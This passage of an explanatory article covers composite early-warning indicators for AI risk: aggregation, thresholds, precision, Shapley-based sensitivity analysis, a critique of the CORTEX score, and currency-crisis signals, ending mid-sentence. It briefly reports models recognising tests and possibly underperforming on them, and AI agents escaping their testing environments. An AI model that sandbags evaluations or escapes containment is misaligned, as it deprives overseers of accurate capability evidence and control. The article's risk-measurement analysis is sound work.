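# Composite early-warning indicators for AI risk and how to find the inputs that drive them

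## What a composite warning indicator is and how one is built

A composite early-warning indicator is a single score or rule, based on several measurements, that is meant to show that a risk is rising before harm occurs. Economists have built such indicators for currency crises, and hospitals use them to identify patients who may be about to deteriorate. For artificial intelligence (AI), the measurements, or inputs, could be a model's results on tests of dangerous skills, the rate at which its safeguards fail, counts of reported incidents, or experts' forecasts. Whoever runs the indicator also chooses a warning threshold, the value that triggers a warning.

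The alternative is a dashboard, which shows the same measurements side by side and leaves readers to combine them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They list areas to watch, such as reasoning on unfamiliar problems and the automation of AI research, and describe the current state of each and what further progress would mean, without combining them into a score. They are also wary of using any one area as an automatic trigger for a response, because AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. That may be because such milestones are poor guides to action, or because nobody had agreed in advance what to do when one was reached.

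The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to the subject. It describes, but does not settle, a dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single summary figure. "Non-aggregators" want to stop once they have a good set of indicators, because they regard any weighting of them as arbitrary. "Aggregators" think a summary figure can capture something real and that policy makers pay attention to it.

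### Why combine measurements at all

One reason to combine measurements is to reduce noise. If four measurements have independent errors of the same size, their average has half the error of any one of them. The OECD handbook gives a similar reason for combining business surveys, which is that a composite lowers the risk of false signals. But the gain is smaller when the errors are positively correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of four still has 79% of the error of a single measurement.

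AI testing has a source of shared error. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If a model held back whenever it recognised a test, it would lower every test-based input at once. More tests of the same sort would not correct this, but a different sort of evidence, such as incident reports, might.

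Combining measurements also widens coverage. Whether an AI system causes harm depends on its abilities, who uses it and how well the targets defend themselves, and no single measurement covers all three. A composite also gives an organisation a single trigger for action. With ten separate readings, people who would rather not act can usually find a reassuring one.

Combining several readings into one score loses detail. Good readings can mask a bad one, and very different problems can produce the same score, which can make the right remedy harder to find. How much detail is lost depends largely on how the composite is built.

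### Building the score

The handbook sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. It covers indicators that compare countries and excludes the "composite leading indicators" that economists use to follow business cycles, because those rest on different statistical methods. Someone building a warning indicator can therefore use the handbook to produce a score, but will need other sources to set the threshold and plan the response.

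Building an indicator starts with stating the risk. The OECD handbook says that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured" and advises builders to start from what they want to measure instead of the data they have. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from SaferAI, gives an example limit, which it calls a risk tolerance, of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The builder then writes out, step by step, how the harm could happen, and these steps suggest what to measure.

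Many of the inputs will be benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. A benchmark score alone does not indicate a level of risk. Campos and colleagues use the term key risk indicator for a measurable proxy for a source of risk, paired with a threshold that triggers action. For example, they consider the risk that a criminal group gets malware into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They suggest asking experts which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to be able to complete to raise the probability of this by ten percentage points. Those tasks would form a benchmark whose scores could be tied to a real-world risk.

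*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and finds weaknesses in each. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but they are poor evidence of how likely anyone is to do harm with it. Incident records are patchy, and software vulnerability trackers typically do not record whether AI played a part. Experts are expensive and need data from the other two sources to judge well. There is no settled way yet to combine the three.

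Gaps in the data can also bias an indicator. The OECD handbook distinguishes values that are missing by chance from values that are missing because of what they are, as when rich households decline to report their income. Most methods for filling gaps assume that values are missing more or less by chance, but no statistical test can rule out the other kind. Experts at the workshop behind the Jackson paper worried that developers publicise good results and not failures. If they do, a builder cannot safely fill the gaps with an average of the published results.

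Inputs arrive in different units, so the builder must put them on a common scale, a step called normalisation. Two methods are common:

- Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest observed value and divides by the range, so that every input runs from 0 to 1.
- Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives extreme readings more effect on the final score.

The main problem to avoid in a warning indicator is a scale that shifts as new results come in. If a model scores 60 on a benchmark where results run from 20 to 80, min–max scaling gives it 0.67. If a rival later scores 100, the same model drops to 0.50, though it is no less capable. Measuring distance from a fixed reference, such as a human expert's performance, avoids this. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes an AI warning system modelled on banking regulation, deliberately uses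 a moving scale and rates each model's autonomy against the most autonomous system yet seen. This suits comparisons between developers, but if all systems become more autonomous together, their ratings stay the same.

The builder next multiplies each input by a number called its nominal weight. The OECD handbook states that all weights, including equal ones, are value judgements. The choice can change the results considerably. In the handbook's running example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second when the weights come from pairwise judgements of which input matters more, using the same data. Correlated inputs can also cause double counting, because two measurements of the same thing enter with the sum of their weights. However, the handbook advises against cutting weights because of a correlation alone, since two inputs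 can move together and still measure different things. This problem is hard to avoid with AI capabilities because they tend to rise together. How far an input moves the score depends on its spread and its correlations with the other inputs, as well as its nominal weight.

The last step in making the score is choosing an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the weighted inputs. The handbook gives an example of two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four inputs. The table adds a third rule, which takes the highest single value.

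| Aggregation rule | Inputs 21, 1, 1, 1 | Inputs 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6 | 6 |
| Geometric mean | 2.14 | 6 |
| Highest value | 21 | 6 |

The arithmetic mean is the same for both. The OECD handbook recommends the geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product) to builders who want to limit how far a strong result can make up for weak ones. That advice assumes that high numbers are good. In a risk score they are usually bad, so the geometric mean plays down the readings that matter most. A system with one alarming reading and three calm ones scores 2.14, which makes it look safer than the arithmetic mean does. A builder who worries about single alarming readings should either use the highest value or reverse the scale so that high numbers mean safety. The drawback of using the highest value is that one faulty measurement is enough to trigger a warning.

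Multiplying risk factors has the same weakness in a stronger form. One of the three metrics in Mehta's proposed dashboard multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach into other systems, each scored from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a sealed test environment has a reach, and therefore a score, close to zero. To address this, Mehta sets a minimum reach value for any highly capable model. Recent incidents support this precaution. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) refers to cases in which AI agents from several leading developers escaped their testing environments.

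### The threshold and what a warning is worth

A score becomes a warning indicator once it has a threshold. Each period falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the indicator issued a warning and whether the event followed. The table shows 1,000 periods, with the event occurring in 1% of them.

| | Event followed | No event followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
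| No warning | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

This table gives three measures. The hit rate is the share of events preceded by a warning, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful periods with a warning, 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of warnings followed by an event, 8 of 107, or about 7.5%, so more than nine in ten warnings are false.

The cause is the rarity of the event. With a base rate p (the share of periods that contain an event), a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f:

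precision = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is small, false alarms from the many quiet periods outnumber the hits. Catching every event would raise precision only to about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, with the hit rate still at 80%, would raise it to about 45%. A higher threshold usually reduces false alarms but also misses more events. If there is a record of past events, a builder can use it to look for an acceptable balance.

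A warning with low precision can still be useful. In the example, a warning raises the probability of the event from 1% to 7.5%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. A response that would reliably prevent the harm is worth making after a warning if it costs less than 7.5% of what the damage would cost. Extra testing might easily meet that condition, but shutting down a widely used service might not.

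### Fixing the response in advance

Agencies that deal with natural hazards count the response as part of the warning system. In *Early warning system*, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) includes communication and preparedness in its definition, along with monitoring and forecasting. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, adds that a system is effective only when people act on its warnings.

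For AI, Campos and colleagues pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, and if the developer cannot achieve that, development stops until it can. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance and the two thresholds determines the third. Companies are less strict in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades companies' safety policies, describes one company that scores the risk remaining after its safeguards on a scale up to 64. The company has not set a level that this score must stay below, so the score does not trigger any action. The reviewers suggested adding such a level.

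Mehta expects AI developers to be tempted to game known thresholds, much as banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their internal risk models. Under the proposed remedy, measurements over a recent window set the normal level of control, so a single well-timed result is less useful to a developer. A bad result on a test of dangerous capabilities can still tighten controls at once.

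It is harder to decide how specific the response should be. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not allow for the symptomless spread of COVID-19. The paper argues that governments can work out which response capabilities they need across many possible futures, but cannot accurately assess and compare the risks. This seems a good reason to keep responses broad, but they still need a trigger because somebody has to decide when to use them.

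### When there are no past events

All of this requires a table of warnings and events, which nobody can fill in for the gravest AI harms. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes AI risk models address have not happened, and that the point of the models is to avoid waiting for them. With no events in the record, the hit rate is undefined. One can still count warnings in quiet periods, but these may not be false alarms, because the harm may have been avoided by luck or because the warning led people to prevent it.

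Even the base rate is largely unknown. Forty quarters without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any constant probability from zero to about 7% per quarter. An indicator with the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the earlier example could then have a precision anywhere from zero to 38%. Policy makers also face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while the harm may come first if they wait for conclusive data.

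Near misses, such as the escapes from test environments, could partly substitute for the missing events, although Jackson and colleagues find that such precursors are not well documented. They also suggest testing how sensitive a model is to its inputs. A builder can vary a doubtful input and see whether the result changes much, or use estimates from different experts and see whether the same inputs remain the most important. A model that passes these tests is less exposed to errors in its data, but it may still misrepresent how the harm would occur.

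## Which input drives a score: a worked example with correlated inputs

When a composite indicator issues a warning, the people who have to respond need to know which input was responsible. The nominal weights seem to answer this, but they can mislead when inputs are correlated. A small invented score is enough to show how:

C = 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.3c

Let a be an AI model's result on a test of hacking skill, b its result on a test of general programming, and c the rate at which its safeguards fail. All three are normally distributed across the models in the sample and standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Models that program well also tend to hack well, so a and b have a correlation of 0.8. c is independent of both.

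Sensitivity analysis usually measures influence as a share of the score's variance, which is the average squared distance of the score from its mean. In a weighted sum of standardised inputs, each input contributes the square of its weight. Each correlated pair adds twice the product of its two weights and its correlation:

variance of C = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² + (2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.532

The term in brackets is 0.192, or 36% of the total, and cannot be attributed to a or b alone. Measures of influence differ mainly in how they treat this term.

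The correlation also changes how often the score warns. With a warning threshold of 1.0, about 8.5% of models would trigger a warning. If a and b were independent, only 4.3% would. (Correlation matters too when a rule requires several indicators to fire together.)

### Three ways to measure influence

The first-order effect of an input is the share of the score's variance that this input alone would explain. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the idea to the statistician Karl Pearson, who asked in 1905 how much variance would remain, on average, if one variable stayed fixed. For b, a model that is one standard deviation above average on the programming test is, on average, 0.8 standard deviations above average on the hacking test. Its expected score is therefore higher by 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, and the first-order effect of b is 0.62² / 0.532 = 0.72. The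 same calculation gives 0.77 for a. Because c is not correlated with the other inputs, its first-order effect is 0.3² / 0.532 = 0.17.

An input's total effect is the share of the score's variance that remains when every other input is known. Because a and b have a correlation of 0.8, knowing a leaves only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of b's variance. The total effect of b is therefore 0.3² × 0.36 / 0.532 = 0.06, and that of a is 0.11. Knowing a and b gives no information about c, so the total effect of c stays at 0.17.

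The Shapley effect comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. Owen applied the Shapley value to variance in 2014. An input's Shapley effect is the extra share of the variance it explains when it is added to the inputs before it, averaged over every possible order. If a comes before b, a explains 0.77 of the variance and b adds 0.06. If b comes first, it explains 0.72 and a adds 0.11. The averages are 0.44 for a and 0.39 for b, and c adds 0.17 in every order.

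| Input | Nominal weight | First-order effect | Total effect | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (hacking test) | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| b (programming test) | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| c (safeguard failures) | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Although b and c have the same nominal weight, b's first-order effect is more than four times c's. A high b usually comes with a high a, which also raises the score, while c is not correlated with any other input. If a and b were independent, b and c would each account for 26% of the variance on all three measures.

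Input c has the smallest first-order effect, because a and b each reveal much of what the other contributes. But it has the largest total effect, because its value can't be inferred from the other inputs. Correlation makes this reversal possible in a simple weighted sum. With independent inputs, an input's total effect is never smaller than its first-order effect.

### Which measure to use

Someone who can afford only one test should look at first-order effects and choose a. Someone who already has all three inputs and wants to save money by dropping one should look at total effects and drop b. Total effects can't be added to find the loss from dropping several inputs together. Dropping both a and b would lose 83% of the variance, not the roughly 17% obtained by adding their total effects of 0.11 and 0.06.

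Shapley effects suit a report that must divide the variance among the inputs, because they add up to one. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) examined dependent inputs and found cases in which first-order and total effects, even together, fail to describe how sensitive a result is to its inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) includes a linear model much like the score here, with three normally distributed inputs. In that model, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total effects, and correlated inputs share the contribution of their correlation.

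Because of this sharing, an input can have a large Shapley effect even if it does nothing in the formula. Suppose the designer removes b and gives its weight to a, so that C = 0.7a + 0.3c. If an analyst still includes b in the calculation, it receives a Shapley effect of 0.27, although changing b would no longer change the score. An older measure, the "effective weight", avoids this by multiplying each input's nominal weight by its covariance with the score and dividing by the score's variance. In the original example, the effective weights are 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17, which also sum to one. Paruolo and colleagues reject the measure because it can be negative, and a negative share of variance is hard to interpret.

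Nominal weights give the rate at which one input can make up for another. A fall of 0.3 in a cancels out a rise of 0.4 in b. These are the relevant figures if a developer might game the score. Training a model to do better on the programming test alone would raise C by 0.3 for each standard deviation of improvement, rather than the 0.62 expected from comparing different models.

For a linear score with normally distributed inputs, all these figures follow exactly from the weights and the correlations. *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2020) uses that case to estimate the effects in more complicated models. In general, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, k. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) presents algorithms that reduce it from the order of k! × k to the order of 2ᵏ, or from about 36 million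 to about a thousand for ten inputs. When a score multiplies its inputs, the effect of one input depends on the level of another. Rabitti and Borgonovo's *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* extends the method to measure such interactions.

A more serious problem for AI indicators is probably the shortage of data. If the correlation of 0.8 came from only 20 models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92. The total effect of b could then be from 0.02 to 0.13. The correlation may also change if developers start building specialised models that hack well but are mediocre at other programming.

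### What analysts found in published indices

Unequal variances, as well as correlation, can make an input's influence differ from its nominal weight. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the overall score, and teaching and administration for about 11% each. Standardising the inputs solves that problem. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has a first-order effect of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications, even though all three still have equal weight.

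The same paper compares nominal weights with first-order effects in six published indices. In the 2009 edition of the UN's Human Development Index, national income per person had three times the nominal weight of school enrolment (a third against a ninth), but their first-order effects were almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.81. The pairwise correlations among the index's four inputs were between 0.70 and 0.81, and Paruolo and colleagues conclude that in such cases the weights are "little more than cosmetic". Negative correlations can make the weights even more misleading. The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weight to the sustainable use of resources and a component called "Sustainable World". Holding the use of resources constant would have removed about two-thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the other component constant would have removed less than a tenth.

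Changing the weights can correct this in some cases. Suppose the designer of the invented score wants first-order effects in the ratio 4 : 3 : 3, to match the nominal weights. According to the formula in Paruolo and colleagues' appendix, b's weight would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.10 and c's would have to rise to about 0.46. Some other targets can't be reached with positive weights. With a weight of zero, b would still have 64% of a's first-order effect because of the correlation. To lower that to 50%, the designer would need to give b a negative weight, so that a better result on the programming test lowered the risk score. Paruolo and colleagues tried to match influence to the stated weights in five of their six indices and needed negative weights in four.

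In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) split each first-order effect into two parts. They predict an input from all the others and measure how much of the score's variance the unpredicted part explains. The rest of the first-order effect is due to correlation. In the invented score, correlation accounts for 0.66 of b's 0.72 and 0.66 of a's 0.77. When the correlated part is this large, changing an input's weight makes little difference to the result.

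Becker and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for weights that would give each component its intended influence. One of their cases is the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and mining industries. Its designers gave reporting practices twice the weight of each of the other three components, but reporting practices had only about 10% more influence than the component on safeguards and quality controls. To reach the intended influence, the program gave safeguards a weight of −0.46. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the program put almost all the weight on reporting practices. South Africa would have dropped 31 places under those weights.

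Becker and colleagues suggest that the other three components could be left out, since reporting practices already carry most of their information, though they do not suggest adopting such weights blindly. Leaving components out may be reasonable for a ranking of countries, but it is riskier for a warning indicator. Two inputs that have always moved together may diverge just when something new is happening, and a builder who has dropped one of them will not see the change.

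### Explaining a single warning

Variance describes a whole set of models, but a decision maker usually wants to know about one. Suppose a new model has a = 1.5, b = 1.4 and c = 0.2, and the warning threshold is 1.0. The score is 0.60 + 0.42 + 0.06 = 1.08, so the indicator issues a warning.

An obvious way to find the cause is ablation, which means removing or neutralising one input and recomputing the score. The analyst can do this in several ways. One is to replace the input with its average, which is 0 for a standardised input. Another is to replace it with the value expected from the other inputs, which is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 for b and 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 for a. A third is to drop the input from the formula and scale up the remaining weights so that they again sum to one.

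| Input ablated | Set to its average | Set to its expected value | Dropped, other weights scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| b | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| c | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.46 |
| a and b together | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

All three ablations of input *a* cancel the warning. Setting *b* to its average or dropping it also cancels the warning, but replacing *b* with the value expected from *a* does not.

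Setting b to its average shows how much the formula adds for this model's programming result. But it describes an unlikely model, 1.5 standard deviations above average at hacking and only average at programming. Only about 2% of models with that hacking result would be average or worse at programming. The expected value is the better replacement if the analyst suspects that the result for b is wrong, for example because the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. The analyst then needs to know whether the remaining evidence still supports a warning.

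Without a reliable b, the score has an expected value of 1.02, only just above the threshold, and a standard deviation of 0.18. The chance that the true score exceeds the threshold is therefore about 54%, so it would be fairer to call the warning uncertain than to say that it survives.

Using expected values also gives b and c the same effect on this warning. Ablating either one lowers the score by 0.06, because b is 0.2 above the value expected from a, and c is 0.2 above its average. An analyst who used averages instead would report that b contributes seven times as much as c. Both statements are correct, but a reader learns little from either without knowing what value replaced the input.

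Replacing one input at a time with its expected value can also fail to reveal any cause of the warning. With the same readings but a correlation of 0.95 between a and b, replacing a would give a score of 1.01, and replacing b would give 1.09. Neither change would cancel the warning, so an analyst might conclude that neither input mattered. But setting both to their averages would reduce the score to 0.06. Analysts should therefore also remove correlated inputs as a group. Becker and colleagues similarly advise treating strongly correlated variables together when reducing uncertainty.

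Shapley values offer a compromise here too. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) distinguish local Shapley values, which divide up a change in a model's predictions, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour across all the data. The same approach can divide up a change in a score between two dates. For this warning, one can start from the average score of 0 and reveal the three readings in every possible order, updating the expected score each time. If a comes first, the expected score rises to 0.96, and b then adds 0.06. If b comes first, it rises to 0.87, and a then adds 0.15. Averaging over all the orders gives about 0.56 for a, 0.46 for b and 0.06 for c, which sum to the actual score of 1.08. This method treats a and b as joint causes, which seems right, but it does not show whether the warning would remain if either one were removed.

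### Testing the design as well as the inputs

So far the formula has stayed fixed. But the weights, the normalisation and the treatment of missing data are open to dispute, and a different choice might have produced no warning. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*, proposed testing these choices while the index is being built. The builder lists the plausible alternatives for each choice, recomputes the index under many combinations, and checks how much the results change and which choice is responsible. They tried this on the UN's technology achievement index, the OECD handbook's running example. Paruolo and colleagues describe the procedure as a stress test of an index, whereas comparing weights with first-order effects tests whether the index is coherent.

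Changing the weights in the invented score can change whether the new model triggers the warning. With equal weights, the model would score 1.03 and still trigger it. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it would score 0.95 and not trigger it. If one drew the three weights at random, with every positive combination that sums to one equally likely, about 59% of the draws would produce a warning.

Whether the model triggers a warning depends almost entirely on the weight of c. It always does when that weight is below a third and never does when it is above 0.39, however the rest is divided between a and b. Because c is the only reassuring reading, giving it more weight leaves less for the other two and lowers the score. A builder who only ablated inputs would have missed this, since c contributes only 0.06 to the score and no ablation of c cancels the warning.

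### CORTEX: a published AI risk score

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, offer an AI risk score with published weights, so outsiders can apply these methods to it. It rates 29 types of vulnerability, such as leaks of personal data, discriminatory outcomes and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input). The formula is:

score = 0.35 × severity + 0.15 × context + 0.15 × governance + 0.10 × technical exposure + 0.10 × environment + 0.15 × residual risk

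Severity combines likelihood and impact, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

severity = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact)

Likelihood depends on how often each type of failure appears among more than 1,200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Impact depends largely on expert judgement. The other five inputs, which Muhammad and colleagues call modifiers, describe the system and its setting, such as how sensitive its use is and how much risk remains after safeguards.

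The severity curve flattens towards the top, although it is meant to raise the score disproportionately when likelihood and impact are both high. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.45 to severity, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.04.

In their main example, a general-purpose chat assistant, the five modifiers have the same values for all 29 vulnerabilities and together add 0.4375 to every score. Severity has a nominal weight of only 0.35, yet it accounts for all the differences between the 29 scores. Because the modifiers are constant, scores can range only from 0.44, for a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero, to 0.77, for one with the highest likelihood and impact. The top band, "critical", starts at 0.85, so no vulnerability of this assistant can reach it.

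The result reverses if one compares systems instead. With Muhammad and colleagues' default values for a healthcare diagnostic assistant, every vulnerability would score 0.125 higher than in the chat assistant, and the modifiers would account for the whole difference. As with the invented score, which input matters most depends on which cases one compares.

To test the stability of the scores, Muhammad and colleagues made 1,000 random draws for each of ten vulnerabilities. They let likelihood and impact vary by up to 10% either way and drew each modifier from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.05. The resulting scores had standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015. Each vulnerability's median score was close to its original score, which they took as confirmation that the model gives a stable estimate for most vulnerabilities.

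Multiplying each modifier's assumed standard deviation by its weight, and combining the results as independent errors, gives a standard deviation of 0.010 with likelihood and impact held fixed. These assumptions almost guaranteed a small spread, so the simulation's results mostly reflect what was assumed. Halving the assumed standard deviations would roughly halve the spread, even if nobody had learned more about the risk. Similarly, the median is close to the original score because the draws are centred on the original inputs.

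Muhammad and colleagues specify no correlations between the modifiers, though a company with poor technical protection probably also has more residual risk. If the modifiers were perfectly correlated, their part of the spread would more than double, from 0.010 to about 0.022. The simulation also keeps the weights and the severity curve's constant of 3 fixed. Muhammad and colleagues mention values of 4 to 5 for more risk-averse users. Using 5 would raise the score for missing audit trails from 0.54 to 0.60, an increase several times the spread that the simulation found.

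Some of the paper's claims about what drives the scores do not match its formula. For missing audit trails, Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs, but under the formula this change would lower the score by 0.0075. They also describe some vulnerabilities as more sensitive than others to particular modifiers, but in a weighted sum a given change in a modifier has the same effect on every score. Missing audit trails and failures to hand a decision to a human have identical inputs, yet their reported spreads are 0.011 and 0.015. With 1,000 draws each, a gap of even 0.001 would rarely occur by chance.

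More consistent simulations would still not show that the scores are accurate. If every modifier were 0.2 too high, every score would be 0.13 too high, but the simulated spread would be the same. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents are underreported in the databases and that the analysis does not propagate errors in the subjective modifier values. Testing accuracy would require evidence from outside the formula, such as whether the highest-scoring vulnerabilities later cause the most harm. The test could use only incidents recorded after the scoring, because past incident counts already determine the likelihood input.

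## Two warning scores tested against outcomes: currency crises and hospital sepsis

Currency crises and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, happen often enough for researchers to check warning scores against what followed. One dataset covers 76 currency crises, and a recent hospital study included 7,401 cases of sepsis. In both fields, people who had not designed the score tested it on new cases.

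### The signals approach

In a currency crisis, investors sell a country's currency so heavily that it loses much of its value, or the central bank uses up much of its foreign reserves defending it. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a warning system now known as the signals approach. It tracks monthly economic inputs, such as exports, and treats an extreme value of any one of them as a signal that a crisis may occur within 24 months. The original sample covered 20 countries from 1970 to 1995.

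The designers recorded a crisis when an index combining the monthly falls in the exchange rate and reserves rose more than three standard deviations above its mean. Crises, like the warnings, are therefore identified using a composite, and the results depend on the quality of the data. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, applied the same definition to the same countries and could not match 14 of the 76 original crises, possibly because of data revisions.

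Each input then needs a threshold. A 30% fall in share prices over a year may be normal in a small emerging market but a sign of serious trouble in an industrial country. The designers therefore set each threshold as a percentile of a country's own record, using the same percentile for every country. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, credit growth gives a signal when it is in the highest fifth of a country's observations, so the growth rate needed for a signal varies by country.

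To choose the percentile, the designers tried a range of values and kept the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate / hit rate

Both rates count months here, and a signal is a hit if a crisis follows within 24 months. An input that gives signals at random has a ratio of about 1. Berg and Pattillo recalculated the ratios for 23 countries and judged 8 of the 15 original inputs informative, whereas the designers had found 12. The best input was the real exchange rate (adjusted for prices) compared with its trend, with a ratio of 0.25.

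Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, tested four ways to combine the signals. The most accurate composite gives each input a nominal weight equal to the inverse of its ratio:

composite = sum of (signal / noise-to-signal ratio), where a signal is 1 or 0

With Berg and Pattillo's ratios, a signal from the real exchange rate adds 4 to the composite, while one from domestic credit, which has a ratio of 0.78, adds only 1.3. Kaminsky then calculated how often a crisis followed each level of the composite. Crises followed 29% of all months, 10% of months when the composite was below 1, 33% when it was between 5 and 7, and 96% when it was above 15.

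The method weights each input separately, so it can count the same problem twice. For example, a sharp fall in reserves can trigger both the signal for reserves and the signal for the ratio of money supply to reserves.

### The Asian crisis of 1997

Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, and crises followed in Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Berg and Pattillo asked how useful the signals approach would have been to someone using it in late 1996. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995, because the 24-month outcomes of later months were not yet known just before the crisis. They then applied the method to the next 20 months in 23 countries and counted a warning whenever the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 25%.

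| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No warning | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The hit rate was 25%, the false-alarm rate 15% and precision 37%. A crisis followed 27% of all months, so a warning raised the probability of a crisis by only about ten percentage points, and the absence of a warning lowered it to 24%.

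A statistical test gave a 1.4% probability that a result this good would arise by chance. But the test treats the 460 months as independent, and consecutive months in one country are often very similar. The 122 pre-crisis months could have come from as few as seven countries, so the evidence is weaker than the 1.4% figure suggests.

Berg and Pattillo also ranked the countries by their predicted risk in 1996 and compared this with how severely each was affected in 1997. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.54. But Thailand, the worst affected, was only 16th of 23 in predicted risk, and Indonesia, the third worst affected, was 18th. The Philippines had the highest predicted risk and was the eighth worst affected. Adding two inputs that economists already considered important before 1997, the current account and the level of the money supply relative to reserves, raised the hit rate to 32%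 and precision to 40%.

Two rival models did no better than guesswork. One of them, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had seven coefficients fitted to 20 countries, and it explained 69% of the variation in how severely those countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to 1997, even its best version explained only 5% of the variation in the countries' rankings.

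The signals approach was therefore the best of the three, though it missed most pre-crisis months and most of its warnings were false. Berg and Pattillo could not find a standard much harder to beat than guesswork. Rating agencies such as Moody's had not warned of the crisis, and currency traders' expectations also had a poor record.

### Why the noise-to-signal ratio misleads

A low noise-to-signal ratio can come from an indicator that hardly ever issues a warning. Suppose a builder has to choose between two thresholds for the same indicator:

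| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Higher threshold | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.455 |

The ratio favours the higher threshold, even though that threshold misses nine in ten pre-crisis periods. Berg and Pattillo's results show the same problem in real data. When they required a probability above 50% for a warning, the method caught only 5 of the 122 pre-crisis months, with one false alarm. Its ratio was 0.07, compared with 0.61 for the 25% cutoff, so a builder who chose the cutoff with the lower ratio would have missed 96% of the pre-crisis months.

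The single inputs have the same problem. In Kaminsky's results, the real exchange rate has the lowest ratio of all the inputs but gives no signal in 73% of pre-crisis months. However, one signal at any time in the 24 months before a crisis may be enough, so an input that signals in only 27% of those months could still give some warning of most crises.

The last column of the table uses an alternative from Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, which a journal published in 2011. They wanted to predict which booms in share and property prices would end in a slump. One reason for choosing booms was that there had been too few banking crises to study, while 18 rich countries had supplied 45 booms that could be classified, 29 of them costly. Their loss function weights misses against false alarms:

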